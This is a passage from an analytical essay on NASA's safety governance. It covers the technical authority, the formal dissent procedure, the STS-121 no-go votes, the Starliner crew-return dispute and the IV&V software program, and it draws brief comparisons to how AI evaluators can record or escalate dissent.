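The board recommended an independent technical engineering authority. According to NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs*, this body would be responsible for the shuttle's technical requirements and for all waivers, which are formal permissions to depart from a requirement. It would also build a systematic way of identifying, analysing and controlling hazards throughout the shuttle's life. The board wanted headquarters to fund the authority directly and give it no responsibility for cost or schedule.

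Waivers mattered because the Challenger and Columbia accidents both began with a known defect. Before Challenger, managers had come to accept the risk of a faulty seal, although it violated a design requirement. Shuttles had also shed foam for years and landed safely before Columbia was lost. If a program can waive its own requirements, each safe flight with a known defect makes the next waiver easier to justify.

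NASA (2013) traces both the technical authority and the protection of dissenting opinions to the board's report. The first version of the technical authority, in 2005, put the chief engineer in charge of a network of specialists with formal warrants to rule on technical matters. NASA soon replaced it with the present arrangement, which covers all spaceflight programs, not just the shuttle. That scope is broader than the board had asked for, but NASA also split the authority three ways and ran much of it through its field centers.

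The engineering authority covers design standards and technical specifications. The safety and mission assurance authority covers hazards, reliability and quality, and the health and medical authority covers crew health.

All three authorities begin with NASA's Administrator, who delegates them to three headquarters officials: the chief engineer, the chief of safety and mission assurance, and the chief health and medical officer. Engineering and safety authority then passes to the center directors, and from them to named people on particular programs and projects. A large project has both a project manager and a chief engineer, who sit in the same meetings. The project manager answers to a mission directorate, a headquarters division that runs programs, while the chief engineer answers to engineering managers at a center. In an interim edition of NPR 7120.5, its rules for spaceflight projects,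 NASA (2024) describes this separation as the cornerstone of how it governs its programs.

The rules also require NASA to pay people with technical authority from money that the program does not control. This removes the problem GAO described in 1990, at least for the people who hold the authority. The centers are less insulated because their funding comes largely from work for the programs. In May 2026 the Administrator, Jared Isaacman, promised to change their funding so that they could maintain critical capabilities "independent of near-term mission assignment" (Isaacman (2026), in *A Message From Administrator Jared Isaacman*), which implies that they could not already do so. A center director who has to win the next project may care about the schedule of the current one, and the board had wanted an authority with no connection to schedules.

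### Where the authority binds

The current revision of the rules, 7120.5F, took effect in August 2021 and is set to expire on August 3, 2026, so the details may change when NASA renews it.

Technical authorities have the most power when a project wants a waiver. The rules specify which organisation can approve a departure from each requirement. A project manager who wants to skip a test required by an engineering standard needs approval from the engineering side, and cannot just note engineering's objection and carry on. Approval is not rare, though, because NASA describes "tailoring" (adapting the requirements to a project) as "both accepted and expected".

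Technical authorities must also formally agree before a program accepts a remaining risk to safety or mission success. They are supposed to judge only the technical merits. If the risk is to people, those who would bear it, or their representative, must also consent before the program manager formally accepts it. The manager remains responsible for the outcome, which makes it harder for the program to avoid blame by saying that the safety office signed off.

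According to NASA's *Dissenting Opinion FAQ’s*, the chief of safety and mission assurance or a delegate can also suspend any operation or project activity in an extreme case that presents an unacceptable risk to people, property or the mission, and can give guidance on how to correct the problem. This is the closest NASA comes to the board's idea of a safety office that can shut down flight preparations. But it is an emergency power, and the chief's agreement is not required for every launch the way the "third key" would have been.

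Outside these areas, technical authorities only advise. They do not decide how much a program may spend or when it should fly. Within these areas, a project manager cannot override a technical authority's refusal, but someone more senior can. If the manager and the authority cannot agree, the dispute goes up both chains of command, level by level, and the Administrator hears the last appeal.

Even this weak veto means that a NASA manager who lacks the engineering authority's approval for a waiver has to persuade a more senior official, who then becomes answerable for the choice. Most AI evaluators cannot force such an appeal. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, for example, can recommend changes to safeguards, but leadership can decide without it. In the terms of the invented example in the first section, the appeal raises R, the cost of overriding a warning, because the manager must spend time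 and reputation on it.

### The dissent procedure, step by step

Technical authorities are a small group of appointed officials. NASA has a separate procedure for dissent that anyone can use, including contractors' staff on a project team and the technical authorities themselves. It began as the "Dissenting Opinion" process in the 2007 edition of the project rules. Suppose an engineer working on a lunar lander thinks the project manager has approved too few tests of a fuel valve.

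1. The engineer tells the team leader or manager, preferably while the team is still discussing the tests, so that the manager knows of the concern before deciding.

2. If the manager goes ahead, the engineer can agree, disagree but fully support the decision, or disagree and declare a Dissenting Opinion. Only the engineer decides whether the matter is important enough. NASA warns that a Dissenting Opinion is "a big deal" and is not for objections such as "I disagree but I can live with it."

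3. The two sides write a memo together. They list the facts they agree on, such as how often the valve has opened and closed in tests, and then set out each position with its reasons and consequences. Each side adds its recommendation. A representative of each view approves the memo, and the parties whom the decision affects state their concurrence.

4. The memo goes to the next level of management and to the relevant technical authority. The level above that receives notice that the dispute exists. If the matter is urgent, the two sides can present it orally, with all the affected organisations in the room, and write it up afterwards.

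5. Management decides and documents the decision. The engineer and the managers who received notice get a copy, and it becomes part of the project's permanent record.

6. An engineer who is unhappy with the result, or with how management handled the dispute, can appeal to the next level, and then the next, as far as the Administrator. The manager on the other side must support the engineer's right to do so and help with the process.

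When people in different chains of command disagree, such as a project manager and a chief engineer, the dispute goes up both chains at the same time, so the manager's superiors never judge it alone. A dispute within a single chain goes up that chain.

The joint memo is the best part of the design. The engineer approves the wording that the decision-maker reads, and the opposing manager has to say which facts are not in dispute. Columbia's managers, by contrast, heard an oral summary of the engineers' analysis from somebody else. NASA reports that programs that had used joint memos found that writing the issue down made it less personal and often settled it before it went higher. Notifying the second level also makes a dissent harder to suppress, because a more senior manager knows to ask about it.

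Management's duty to answer a dissent is weaker than it could be. Managers must respond in writing, but NASA's guide calls only for "timely" resolution and sets no deadline. It names no penalty for managers who ignore their duties, and it does not address what happens to the engineer's career afterwards. An engineer who loses every appeal has a complete written record, but it goes into the project's files, not to Congress or the public, so outsiders might see it only after an accident or through a request for government records.

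Work on the valve can continue during the dispute. Under the project rules, a manager and a technical authority should settle a disagreement before the manager acts, if possible. But the manager may proceed "at risk" in the meantime if this seems best for the project, and must then inform the next level in both chains. This rule is sensible for most engineering work, since a project can build a part during the dispute and scrap it later. It gives much less protection in the last hours before a launch, because nobody can reverse a launch. The urgent oral route and the safety chief's power to suspend work matter most at that point. The next section covers STS-121 in 2006 and Boeing's Starliner in 2024, which tested the arrangement close to a flight decision.

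The procedure might not have saved Columbia. It would have given the engineers a recognised way to put their request before the Mission Management Team within hours. But it starts only when somebody declares a dissent, and Rocha was reluctant even to send an email above his own managers. The engineers also had no finding to defend yet, and wanted a photograph to find out whether there was a problem. A dissent procedure suits people who believe a decision is wrong better than people who only suspect it. The rules would probably have helped most by making it normal to go over a manager's head, which depends on whether staff know the procedure and trust it.

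### The 2018 review

In February 2017, NASA began its own review of these questions to find out whether it was meeting the intent of the accident board's report. The review was part of the Business Services Assessment, a set of reviews of NASA's support functions, and covered the authorities' roles, governance, funding and dealings with the programs. Two councils of senior managers considered the results together on April 12, 2018, and NASA's *BSA Technical Authority Deep Dive* (2018) records their decisions on five proposals.

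The review team had recommended narrowing the scope of formal technical authority, but after comments came in, the council kept the scope as it was. It also kept the existing model of independent funding, but ordered the chief financial officer to work out the minimum core of technical authority that NASA should fund independently, and to look for gaps and possible excesses. The memo names the health and medical authority as one area to check for gaps. Fifteen years after Columbia, NASA apparently had no agreed minimum for what independent funding should cover.

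Another instruction was to update the documents on funding sources "to match the existing practices as required". This is reasonable if the practices were sound and the documents were out of date. But if some technical authorities had begun relying on program funding again, the instruction would have changed the rule to permit it. The memo does not give enough detail to tell which was the case.

The council also asked the authorities to clarify roles, in particular the part that the director of Johnson Space Center, where NASA's astronauts are based, plays in accepting risk to a crew. It ordered a plan to teach the lessons of Challenger and Columbia to mid-level and early-career staff, many of whom would not have worked at NASA during either accident.

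The review team had proposed guidelines for when an ordinary disagreement should become a formal one. The memo distinguishes the two only by capital letters, as "do" and "DO", which might have confused staff. The council decided against the guidelines and instead asked for better communication of the existing path, a faster path where appropriate, workforce training, and a renewed commitment to openness from senior leaders. Guidelines might have made the threshold clearer, but leaving the choice to the dissenter avoids giving managers grounds to tell an engineer that a concern does not qualify.

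Some of these decisions led to changes in the rules. In August 2020 NASA updated the procedure and renamed it "Formal Dissent", according to the change history of its governance handbook (NASA (2020)). A year later, Revision F of the project rules kept the procedure and added an expedited escalation path. In December 2023 NASA amended the handbook to clarify aspects of technical authority.

The council assigned this planning to the chief engineer, the safety chief and the chief health and medical officer, who led the three authorities under review. They had to present a plan by September 2018 and then report progress every quarter until they finished. NASA marked the memo for internal use only, but The Black Vault, a website that collects government records released under freedom of information law, published a copy.

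### The associate administrator becomes chief engineer

NASA (2026) announced a realignment on May 22, 2026, that changed the top of both chains of command. The mission directorates now report directly to the Administrator instead of the associate administrator, the agency's most senior civil servant. The center directors still report to the associate administrator, Amit Kshatriya, who is now also NASA's chief engineer. He replaces Joe Pellicciotti, who is retiring.

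Isaacman argues that Kshatriya can give objective technical advice because he no longer manages the programs. He presented the change as more consistent with the accident board's conclusions. His argument has some merit. Engineering authority runs through the center directors, who already report to Kshatriya, so one person now heads a single reporting line separate from the programs. Kshatriya also has more rank than most previous chief engineers had when they disagreed with the head of a directorate. Scott Pace, a space policy scholar and former NASA official, said in SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Announces Major Reorganization* (2026) that the plan "looks reasonable and reflects many past lessons learned".

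However, the separation is incomplete on paper. Under revision F, the associate administrator approves the agreements that commit each program to its goals. Unless NASA rewrites this rule, the chief engineer will approve program commitments and also oversee the engineering requirements that those programs may later want to waive. The change also leaves only the Administrator, who sets the schedule, above both sides of an engineering dispute. Before May, the associate administrator could have settled a dispute between a directorate and the chief engineer without being a party to it. Isaacman also writes in his letter that Kshatriya will empower the technical authorities with a bias toward achieving NASA's goals "with rigorous impatience", so the chief engineer has to consider the pace of work too.

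Isaacman also gave Kshatriya 60 days to recommend how to "better align, integrate, and empower" the technical authorities while keeping them independent. One idea was to add a fourth authority, for operations, to represent the people who fly and control the missions. The recommendations, due in July, go to the Administrator. Isaacman did not promise in his letter to publish them.

Because Kshatriya has two jobs, a deputy will do much of the daily engineering work. That post also changed hands in the autumn. According to *NASA Names Astronaut Christina Koch Acting Deputy Chief Engineer* (Dodson, 2026), Koch was to become acting deputy on November 1. She is an engineer who flew on the Artemis II mission around the Moon this year, so she has firsthand experience of taking the risk.

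Congress has one regular source of information on these arrangements, the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which it created after the Apollo fire. After Columbia, it required the panel to report every year to Congress and the Administrator on whether NASA was complying with the accident board's recommendations (NASA). The panel cannot order anything, and it has misjudged NASA before. In 1996 it concluded that handing much of the shuttle's operation to a single contractor had not created unacceptable risks, but three years later another review team found the program's safety organisation insufficiently independent. The panel's report for 2025 listed technical authority among the linked causes of NASA's biggest challenges, alongside the workforce, budgets and the way the agency buys its spacecraft, according to New Space Economy's *NASA’s Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel Releases 2025 Annual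 Report* (2026). The panel released its report in February, three months before Isaacman combined the two posts.

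## Two flight decisions with open disagreement: STS-121 and Starliner

In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its safety chief both refused to endorse the launch of the shuttle Discovery on mission STS-121, and the Administrator decided to fly anyway. In the summer of 2024, NASA and Boeing staff argued for weeks over whether two astronauts should come home in Boeing's Starliner, and NASA brought the capsule back empty.

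### Foam on the ice/frost ramps

Discovery's previous flight, in July 2005, was the first after the loss of Columbia. A one-pound piece of foam broke off a wind deflector on its fuel tank. The foam hit nothing, but NASA removed the deflectors before the next flight. The most worrying remaining foam was on the ice/frost ramps, which insulate 37 brackets on the outside of the tank. Without the insulation, ice could form on the brackets before launch and then break off.

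NASA also tried to replace the ramps, but a large chunk of the new design blew off in a wind tunnel, while the old design shed only a little foam. Administrator Michael Griffin and other senior managers therefore chose to fly the old ramps for a few missions while engineers worked on a better design. According to *Reducing risk by reducing foam* (Harwood, 2006), Bryan O'Connor, the head of safety and mission assurance, and Christopher Scolese, the chief engineer, already opposed this when the tank was about to leave for Florida.

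The largest piece of foam known to have come off a ramp in flight weighed about 0.09 pounds, compared with 1.67 pounds for the piece that doomed Columbia. The engineers' analysis allowed for pieces of up to 0.2 pounds, which could cause catastrophic damage if they broke away from the worst place at the worst moment. But engineers who cut up a tank had found cracks under the thick foam, and nobody could explain why cracked ramps had not shed larger pieces.

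A safety panel at Marshall Space Flight Center, the NASA center in charge of the tank, objected to how the tank's builder, Lockheed Martin, measured the danger from foam loss. According to *Dissent against STS-121 launch was widespread* (Bergin, 2006), the company compared foam losses with a limit of 0.08 pounds, which reflected what the manufacturing process could achieve. The panel believed the limit for the shuttle's safety was around 0.004 pounds, a twentieth as much, though nobody had fully defined it. A tank could therefore meet its own requirements and still shed enough foam to destroy a shuttle. Marshall's engineers expected four pieces of foam to come off the ramps during the launch.

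NASA ranked hazards on a grid with four levels of likelihood and three of severity. The shuttle program put the ramps in the worst box, "probable/catastrophic". Harwood (2006), *Officials tell reporters about 'no-go' shuttle launch votes*, reports that Discovery's flight was the first in shuttle history with a system that NASA formally classed as an unacceptable risk.

People did not agree on what "probable" meant. Harwood (2006), in *Debate still rages about shuttle fuel tank foam risks*, took it to mean that a disaster was probable over the shuttle's 17 remaining flights, but five days later he gave the period as about 100 flights. If "probable" means an even chance, the risk per flight is about 4% over 17 flights and about 0.7% over 100.

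Griffin rejected the label, pointing out that the shuttle had flown 114 times with these ramps and that they had caused neither of its two losses. This is a good argument against the 4% figure, since at that risk the chance of 114 flights without a loss to the ramps would be only about 1%, but a poor one against 0.7%, at which the chance would be about 45%. All those flights also had the wind deflectors, which Discovery's tank no longer had, although O'Connor said that engineers had looked for unusual effects on the ramps and expected none.

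### The no-go votes

The flight readiness review took place at Kennedy Space Center on June 16 and 17. About 250 people filled the room, and others followed from overflow rooms. Bill Gerstenmaier, the associate administrator for space operations, polled the members of the review board. Everyone was "go" except O'Connor and Scolese.

Each member then had to sign a Certificate of Flight Readiness printed with the words "I concur with proceeding with this mission". Scolese and O'Connor crossed out those words. Scolese wrote "I remain no go based upon potential loss of vehicle", and O'Connor wrote a similar note (Harwood, 2006, *Opposition to flight hinges on risk to shuttle, not crew*). Both added that they did not intend to appeal.

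Bergin reports that the office responsible for integrating the shuttle's propulsion systems also called the risk unacceptable, and that the Marshall panel thought the flight needed a waiver, but NASA flew without one. But the tank's project office favoured launching, and Gerstenmaier said in SpaceRef's *NASA STS-121 Post Flight Readiness Review Briefing (Transcript)* (2006) that engineers had argued on both sides.

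The program's manager, Wayne Hale, agreed with the "probable/catastrophic" label but still wanted to fly. He rated the ramps that high because he thought the risk was too great for a program manager to accept alone. O'Connor also used his no-go vote partly to make sure the decision reached Griffin, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Officials Explain Dissent Over Shuttle Launch*. Both the risk grid and the vote served as escalation channels.

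A dissent at this review would normally have led to another review at a higher level. Because Griffin was already attending this one, O'Connor and Scolese made their case to him directly. They discussed the ramps with him the day before everyone signed, and he formally accepted the risk during the review.

### Why Griffin flew and why nobody appealed

Griffin's main reason was that foam could make re-entry dangerous but could not stop the shuttle from reaching orbit, where the crew would inspect the heat shield. If they found serious damage, they could try to repair it or wait on the International Space Station. Hale said the station could support them for about 82 days, and NASA could launch the shuttle Atlantis to fetch them within six or seven weeks. Russian Soyuz capsules offered another way home.

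Griffin also wanted to fly because of the schedule. The government planned to retire the shuttle in 2010, and NASA needed about 16 more flights to finish the station. He feared that waiting now would force crews to fly too often in the last year or two. He called this a programmatic risk, and said he would move to shut the program down if NASA lost another shuttle. Hale added that NASA had just removed the deflectors, the largest aerodynamic change in the shuttle's history, and that test pilots and engineers like to fly one big change before making the next.

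O'Connor and Scolese accepted the argument about the crew. They thought the foam could lead to the loss of a shuttle but was unlikely to kill anyone, so they withheld their agreement without fighting the decision. Griffin was also the last level of appeal within NASA. To take the issue further, they would have had to go outside the agency or resign, and O'Connor said he did not think it was worth throwing down his badge.

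The rescue plan was the weakest part of the case for flying. O'Connor acknowledged that engineers would not have time to change the ramps before Atlantis launched, so the rescuers would have flown with the same defect. A damaging strike on Discovery would also have been evidence that the pessimistic estimates were right. NASA would probably still have sent Atlantis to rescue the crew, but the risk to the crews was more closely tied to the risk to the vehicle than the two notes on the certificate implied.

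Gerstenmaier told reporters about the no-go votes that same afternoon, two weeks before the planned launch. One reporter asked Griffin to explain in plain terms how two officials could oppose the launch yet not object to it. Scolese and O'Connor declined interviews on the Monday but spoke to the press on the Wednesday. In a joint statement quoted in *NASA’s Chief Engineer, Safety Officer Weigh in on STS-121 Launch Decision*, they repeated that NASA should redesign the ramps before the flight. NASA also released documents from the review. Outsiders could therefore read the dissent while Griffin could still change his mind, which NASA's ordinary dissent procedure does not guarantee.

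Discovery launched on July 4, after bad weather had stopped two attempts, and landed safely on July 17.

### Starliner's thrusters and helium leaks

NASA had Boeing and SpaceX each build a capsule to take astronauts to the International Space Station, so that it would still have one if the other could not fly. SpaceX's Crew Dragon first carried astronauts in 2020. Boeing's Starliner first did so on June 5, 2024, when Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams launched on a test flight planned to last one to two weeks.

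The capsule leaked helium, which pushes propellant to the thrusters, both before and after launch. As it approached the station, five of its thrusters failed, and it could no longer move forward or fully control its orientation. Flight controllers and the crew recovered four of them and docked. Charlie Precourt, a former shuttle commander on the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, said that without some recovery, the capsule might not have been controllable for either docking or a return to Earth.

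Boeing and NASA knew about the thrusters' weakness. Some had failed on both uncrewed test flights, in 2019 and 2022, and tests before the 2019 flight had shown that they might exceed their qualified temperature limits. According to the later investigation report, as described in The Space Review's *We failed them*, NASA accepted the risk for the crewed flight without resolving the heating problem.

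Ground tests that summer identified a likely mechanism, in which a Teflon part in the thruster heated up, swelled and partly blocked the propellant. Engineers could not work out how much firing would cause a thruster to lose power again. This mattered because the capsule needed the small thrusters to hold its position during the engine burn that brings it out of orbit.

### The dispute over the crew's return

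NASA staff were on both sides of the dispute. Boeing and NASA's Commercial Crew Program, which managed the Starliner contract, signalled all summer that they expected the astronauts to return in the capsule. The station program, the directorate that runs flight operations, and the technical authorities did not agree.

The arguments took place mainly in meetings of the Starliner mission management team. The team published no agenda, so people felt they had to attend every meeting in case the decision was made there. Technical staff said they had too little time between meetings to analyse the data. Staff from outside Boeing and the program felt particularly excluded, according to Scientific American.

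Some thought that NASA had to show the capsule was unsafe before anyone would rule it out. Columbia's engineers had faced a similar demand. Precourt's panel thought NASA should have planned by default to return the crew on another vehicle unless engineers learned how to prevent the failures. *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously* (Clark, 2025) reports the panel's finding that risk ownership and decision-making authority had been unclear for an "excessive" time. The panel blamed this partly on NASA's failure to declare a mishap or a "high visibility close call" soon after docking, which would have put its safety office in charge of an investigation.

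On August 14, NASA officials answered rumours of formal dissents by saying there was nothing to dissent from because nobody had reached a decision yet. Russ DeLoach, the safety chief, said most people wanted more work before deciding. He also said he had been concentrating on preventing "organizational silence", even if it slowed things down.

NASA's leaders decided on August 24 to bring Starliner back without the astronauts. Jim Free, the associate administrator, said that engineers still did not fully understand the physics of the thrusters. Officials described the decision as unanimous, according to The Space Review's *Whither Starliner?*. Boeing had said on August 2 that it was confident in the capsule, and by then it had stopped appearing at NASA's briefings. Wilmore and Williams stayed on the station and came home on a Crew Dragon in March 2025. NASA had taken two other astronauts off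 that flight to free seats for them.

### What the investigators found

In February 2025 NASA chartered an independent team to investigate the flight. The team finished in November, and NASA published a redacted version of its report in February 2026. For the section on organisational problems, the investigators interviewed 66 people, from senior managers to line engineers.

According to a passage reproduced in Roberto (2026), *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure*, program and Boeing leaders consistently conveyed that they were ready to undock with the crew. The technical authorities and others "felt their input was undervalued or ignored", and it took a "governance intervention" to make sure engineers analysed more data before the final decision. The passage does not identify who intervened or how. Some staff kept quiet, thinking that the program's leaders had already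 decided. One interviewee recalled people saying "Why bother?"

NASA gave a calmer account at the time. In September 2024 Steve Stich, the manager of the Commercial Crew Program, said he would not call the discussions heated and that it had not been "a yelling screaming kind of meeting". The investigators quoted one participant who recalled yelling and another who called it "probably the ugliest environment that I've been in". The interviews are better evidence, because Stich ran the program whose conduct was at issue. People can exaggerate old quarrels a year later, but several interviewees raised the behaviour without being asked about it.

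Jared Isaacman, who became Administrator in December 2025, classified the flight as a Type A mishap, NASA's most serious category, in part because the costs were about 100 times the $2 million threshold. According to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026), he said advocacy for the program had "exceeded reasonable bounds" and created a culture of mistrust. He thought senior leaders, including then-Administrator Bill Nelson, should have stepped in. By June 2026 the program had updated its rules on who does what during a mission, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA Boeing committed to Starliner 1 launch despite unclear timeline* (2026).

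Written roles may not be enough. Before Starliner launched, the safety panel asked about them, and NASA assured it that everyone understood them, according to The Spokesman-Review. The panel worried that, without clear roles, contractors whose interests differ from NASA's could end up making decisions about risk.

### What each dissent changed

Astronauts bore the physical risk in both cases, while the institutions had programs, schedules and money at stake. Discovery's commander, Steve Lindsey, publicly supported the launch. Wilmore and Williams pressed for the data, testing and leadership attention needed for a safe return, according to *Message from Jared Isaacman* (2026). Griffin risked the shuttle program if he launched and a crowded schedule if he waited. Boeing had already lost $1.6 billion on Starliner, and the Commercial Crew Program wanted a second working capsule.

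Griffin made the 2006 STS-121 decision himself and defended it as his own. In 2024, staff spent much of the summer unsure who would make the Starliner decision. That uncertainty made the formal dissent procedure hard to use, because a dissent needs a decision to oppose. The program could signal for weeks what outcome it expected without deciding anything, and by the time NASA's leaders decided, nobody disagreed.

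O'Connor and Scolese gave Griffin their objections before he accepted the risk, and put them in writing when they signed. Their dissent did not move the launch date, but it made Griffin accept the risk himself and explain his reasons in public. NASA's (2006) slides for the review show that the program had cleared the ramp foam for only two flights, but Hale already wanted a redesign, so the dissenters may not deserve credit for that limit.

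The objections to Starliner changed more than those to STS-121, although NASA described no formal dissent. They led to further analysis, and without them the crew might well have come home in the capsule. It also helped the objectors that the astronauts could wait safely on the station for another vehicle. In 2006, Griffin's best argument for launching STS-121 had been that its crew could take refuge there too.

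OpenAI's outside testers have fewer ways to record dissent than O'Connor and Scolese had, because the testers have no certificate on which to cross out the words "I concur".

### Is an overridden dissent a failure?

Critics of the 2006 launch of STS-121 had a serious case. Falling foam had caused the loss of Columbia three years earlier, and NASA's heads of engineering and safety both wanted to fix the foam before the launch. The Administrator approved the flight anyway, partly because of the schedule, although the accident board had wanted technical judgement kept separate from schedules. The program itself called the hazard unacceptable, so it is fair to ask what could stop a flight if objections from both officials could not.

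Griffin answered that NASA would not need an Administrator if it flew only when everybody agreed. Someone has to weigh the schedule against the hazard, and this is consistent with the board's principle as long as the engineers do not have to do it. O'Connor and Scolese judged the foam, which Griffin then considered along with everything else. Their no-go votes may also have been easier to cast because they could not stop the launch. An official whose single vote would ground the fleet would face much more pressure to change it.

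The second view fits STS-121 better. The dissenters' objections reached the person who could stop the launch, in their own words and in time, and both men said afterwards that they had been fully heard. But a single case cannot distinguish this system from one in which the Administrator listened politely and always flew. Only a longer record of no-go votes, including those that stopped a flight, could do that. Hale could recall at least one earlier no-go recommendation, from a subsystem manager.

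Starliner shows why looking at overrides alone is not enough to judge a decision process, because silence can look like agreement in the official record. NASA reported a unanimous decision with no dissent to override, but the investigators found intimidated staff and a process that needed intervention.

### What a safe landing proves

Discovery's safe return is weak evidence about whether Griffin was right. If the foam had a 4% chance of destroying the shuttle, Discovery would still have come home 96 times out of 100, compared with about 99 times if the chance was 0.7%, so one landing can hardly distinguish between these estimates. Photographs of the tank were better evidence, because they could show how much foam had come off and from where.

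Starliner also landed safely, on target in New Mexico, so Boeing's supporters could argue that the astronauts should have been on board. Stich said that none of the faults on the way down would have prevented a safe return, but that NASA had still been right to leave the crew behind.

One of the faults supports him less than it seems to. A thruster on the crew module failed, leaving only one to control movement in one direction, and the investigators wrote that losing that one too would have killed a crew. But the failed thruster had a different design from those that engineers had argued about all summer, so its failure does not show that the objectors were right about the others. They were right because nobody could predict how the suspect thrusters would behave and the astronauts had another way home, both of which would have been true even if every thruster had worked.

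## Where NASA's software verification program sits and who pays for it

NASA's Independent Verification and Validation (IV&V) Program, based in Fairmont, West Virginia, looks for faults in the software of the agency's most critical missions while developers are still writing it. The program cannot stop a launch, and it relies on project managers to fix what it finds. But it reports to NASA's safety chief, and a central budget pays for its work, so a project manager cannot end an unwelcome analysis by cutting its funding.

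### From Challenger to Fairmont

After the Challenger accident, the National Research Council, part of the National Academies, reviewed how NASA assessed the shuttle's risks and learned that the company that developed the shuttle's software had also checked it. In 1988 the council advised NASA to have the software checked by people outside both the shuttle program and the centers that developed and operated the shuttle. As a result, the headquarters safety office, which NASA had opened in 1986, took on the job, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Independent Verification and Validation Program* (2014).

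Congress chose the location of NASA's software verification program by requiring the agency, in its fiscal 1992 appropriation, to give West Virginia University $10 million to establish an independent verification and validation (IV&V) facility. Under the grant, the university's research corporation would own the building and pay to run it. In June 1993, during construction, a university official wrote to two members of Congress from West Virginia, Senator Robert Byrd and Representative Alan Mollohan, to ask for help getting NASA to cover the running costs. NASA agreed to pay a month later, though the auditors could not find out what either man did. By September 2013, NASA had spent about $82.8 million running a building that it did not own and that had cost $12 million.

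NASA dates the program to 1993. The safety office directs its work, and a field center administers it. NASA's *IMS Version History Overflow* (2016), a log of changes to the program's documents, records that staff put a procedure into "Ames format" in April 1998. This suggests that Ames Research Center in California ran the facility at the time, though a formatting change is weak evidence. Goddard Space Flight Center in Maryland runs it now. Neither was a main shuttle center, so both choices fitted the council's advice.

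According to NASA's *IV&V Organization*, the program's director reports directly to the chief of safety and mission assurance, but the program also appears on Goddard's organisation chart as a direct report of the center's director. Goddard manages missions that the program checks, including the James Webb Space Telescope. A host with its own missions could hinder the program through hiring or office space, so the program needs its reporting line to headquarters.

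NASA Watch, a blog about the agency, reported that Bryan O'Connor, the safety chief who refused to endorse the STS-121 launch, once visited Fairmont unexpectedly just before Christmas and relieved the program's director of his duties immediately. Whatever the reason, the safety chief hears the program's complaints about projects and can also remove the director who brings them. The president has to give Congress the reasons for dismissing the Pentagon's testing director, but the director in Fairmont has no such protection.

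### Who chooses the projects

Under the 2009 edition of NASA's software engineering rules, NPR 7150.2, the safety chief chose which projects received independent verification and validation (IV&V). The chief engineer's office kept an inventory of the agency's software and used it to draw up a list of candidates. NASA's criteria included whether a project had safety-critical software, meaning software that could cause a hazard or that helps control one. A board of advisors then recommended which projects to fund.

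This process depended on a complete inventory of software projects. SpaceRef's *NASA OIG* (2003) summarises an audit from that year, which found that NASA could not provide a full list of the projects it should have been assessing. By 2014 the auditors thought NASA identified and selected projects appropriately but did not have enough money for all of them. The board identified 17 projects for fiscal 2014, and the president's budget request of $31.3 million would have paid for nine. Congress provided at least $39.1 million, and the extra $7.8 million paid for four more projects at about $2 million each for the year. These included the asteroid mission OSIRIS-REx and the Mars lander InSight. Four projects, three of them Earth-observing missions, were still left without money for verification.

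The safety chief chaired the board, which also included the chief engineer, the chief information officer, Goddard's director, the IV&V director and a representative of each mission directorate. The directorates therefore had a say in how NASA divided its limited checking among their projects. Their representatives knew the missions, but a directorate might reasonably prefer to keep its own late or troubled projects off the list.

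The current edition of NASA's software rules, 7150.2D, requires independent verification and validation (IV&V) on every Category 1 project, which broadly means the agency's most expensive and important ones. It also requires IV&V on Category 2 projects that carry payloads in the two classes where NASA tolerates the least risk. The head of a mission directorate can add other projects. The program manager must ensure that IV&V is done once a project passes an early approval point called Key Decision Point A.

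NASA's *SWE-131*, which records changes to a related rule, shows that in revision B the safety chief lost the job of selecting projects for IV&V. But under NASA's *SWE-223*, the chief gained the final decision on any proposal to tailor the IV&V requirement, including proposals to exempt a project. A directorate can therefore add a project to the IV&V list but cannot remove one without the chief's approval.

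The new rule works better for a project that nobody wants to check, because the project now gets IV&V unless the safety chief agrees to exempt it. Under the old rule, it went unexamined unless the chief selected it. However, the chief also oversees the program that does the IV&V. A chief with too little money for all the required projects can exempt some of them to fit the budget, and nobody outside the safety office has to agree that the remaining coverage is enough.

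### A satellite that went without

In 2009 NASA identified the software for TDRS-K, a satellite that relays communications between the ground and other spacecraft, as a candidate for independent verification and validation (IV&V), but had no money to check it. The project's managers decided to do extra verification and validation themselves, though no rule required it. The people who did this work were technically independent of the developers, but the NASA Office of Inspector General did not count the work as independent because it was not managerially or financially separate.

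After launch, the flight software let noise from a gyro, an instrument that senses the spacecraft's orientation, interfere with its operations, and the satellite had trouble reaching its proper orbit. Ground controllers had to send up a software change to fix this. The IV&V Program had listed "achieving orbit" as a high-risk capability and could have examined the software that controlled the gyro, though the auditors said it might not have found the fault. One case cannot show that a fully independent team would have done better than the project's own, which may have caught other faults that never caused trouble.

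The stronger criticism is about record-keeping. The project's risk database did not contain the gyro problem, so another mission with a similar design could not learn about it there. In January 2013 the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel had recommended a formal waiver for projects that qualified for IV&V but did not get it, with a record of why the risk was accepted. NASA issued new guidance that December, but the auditors found that it did not explicitly require projects to document the reason. NASA agreed to add that requirement by June 2015.

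A project with a waiver still bears the risk. In 2014, a project without independent verification and validation (IV&V) had to accept its software risks or find another way to reduce them. Under older guidance, NASA expected projects left out for lack of funds to pay for IV&V themselves or get a waiver. NASA policy at the time made the Fairmont facility the only provider, so a manager who paid could not choose a more lenient reviewer, as an AI company can.

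### What happens to a finding

Suppose that the program had checked TDRS-K under the present rules and an analyst had found the gyro fault a year before launch.

The fault would first have had to fall within the agreed scope of the work. The program assesses which software poses the greatest risk and negotiates an IV&V Project Execution Plan with the project. NASA's software assurance standard, NASA-STD-8739.8B, requires the safety technical authority to review and agree to the plan. Under the same standard, an independent team decides for itself what to examine and how, which fits awkwardly with negotiating the plan. Some negotiation is unavoidable because the project has to supply the source code and the checkers cannot cover everything. The technical authority's approval gives the checkers some help if a project tries to keep its weakest software out of scope.

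The analyst would record the defect and report it to the project's managers, engineers and software assurance staff. The developers do not have to approve the report first. NASA recommends reporting early, before the project has settled the design.

The project manager defines the severity levels for software faults, and assurance staff check that the project applies them accurately. A high-severity fault triggers an analysis of its root cause and of the process that let it through, so a project that is behind schedule has a reason to rate a fault lower than the analyst would.

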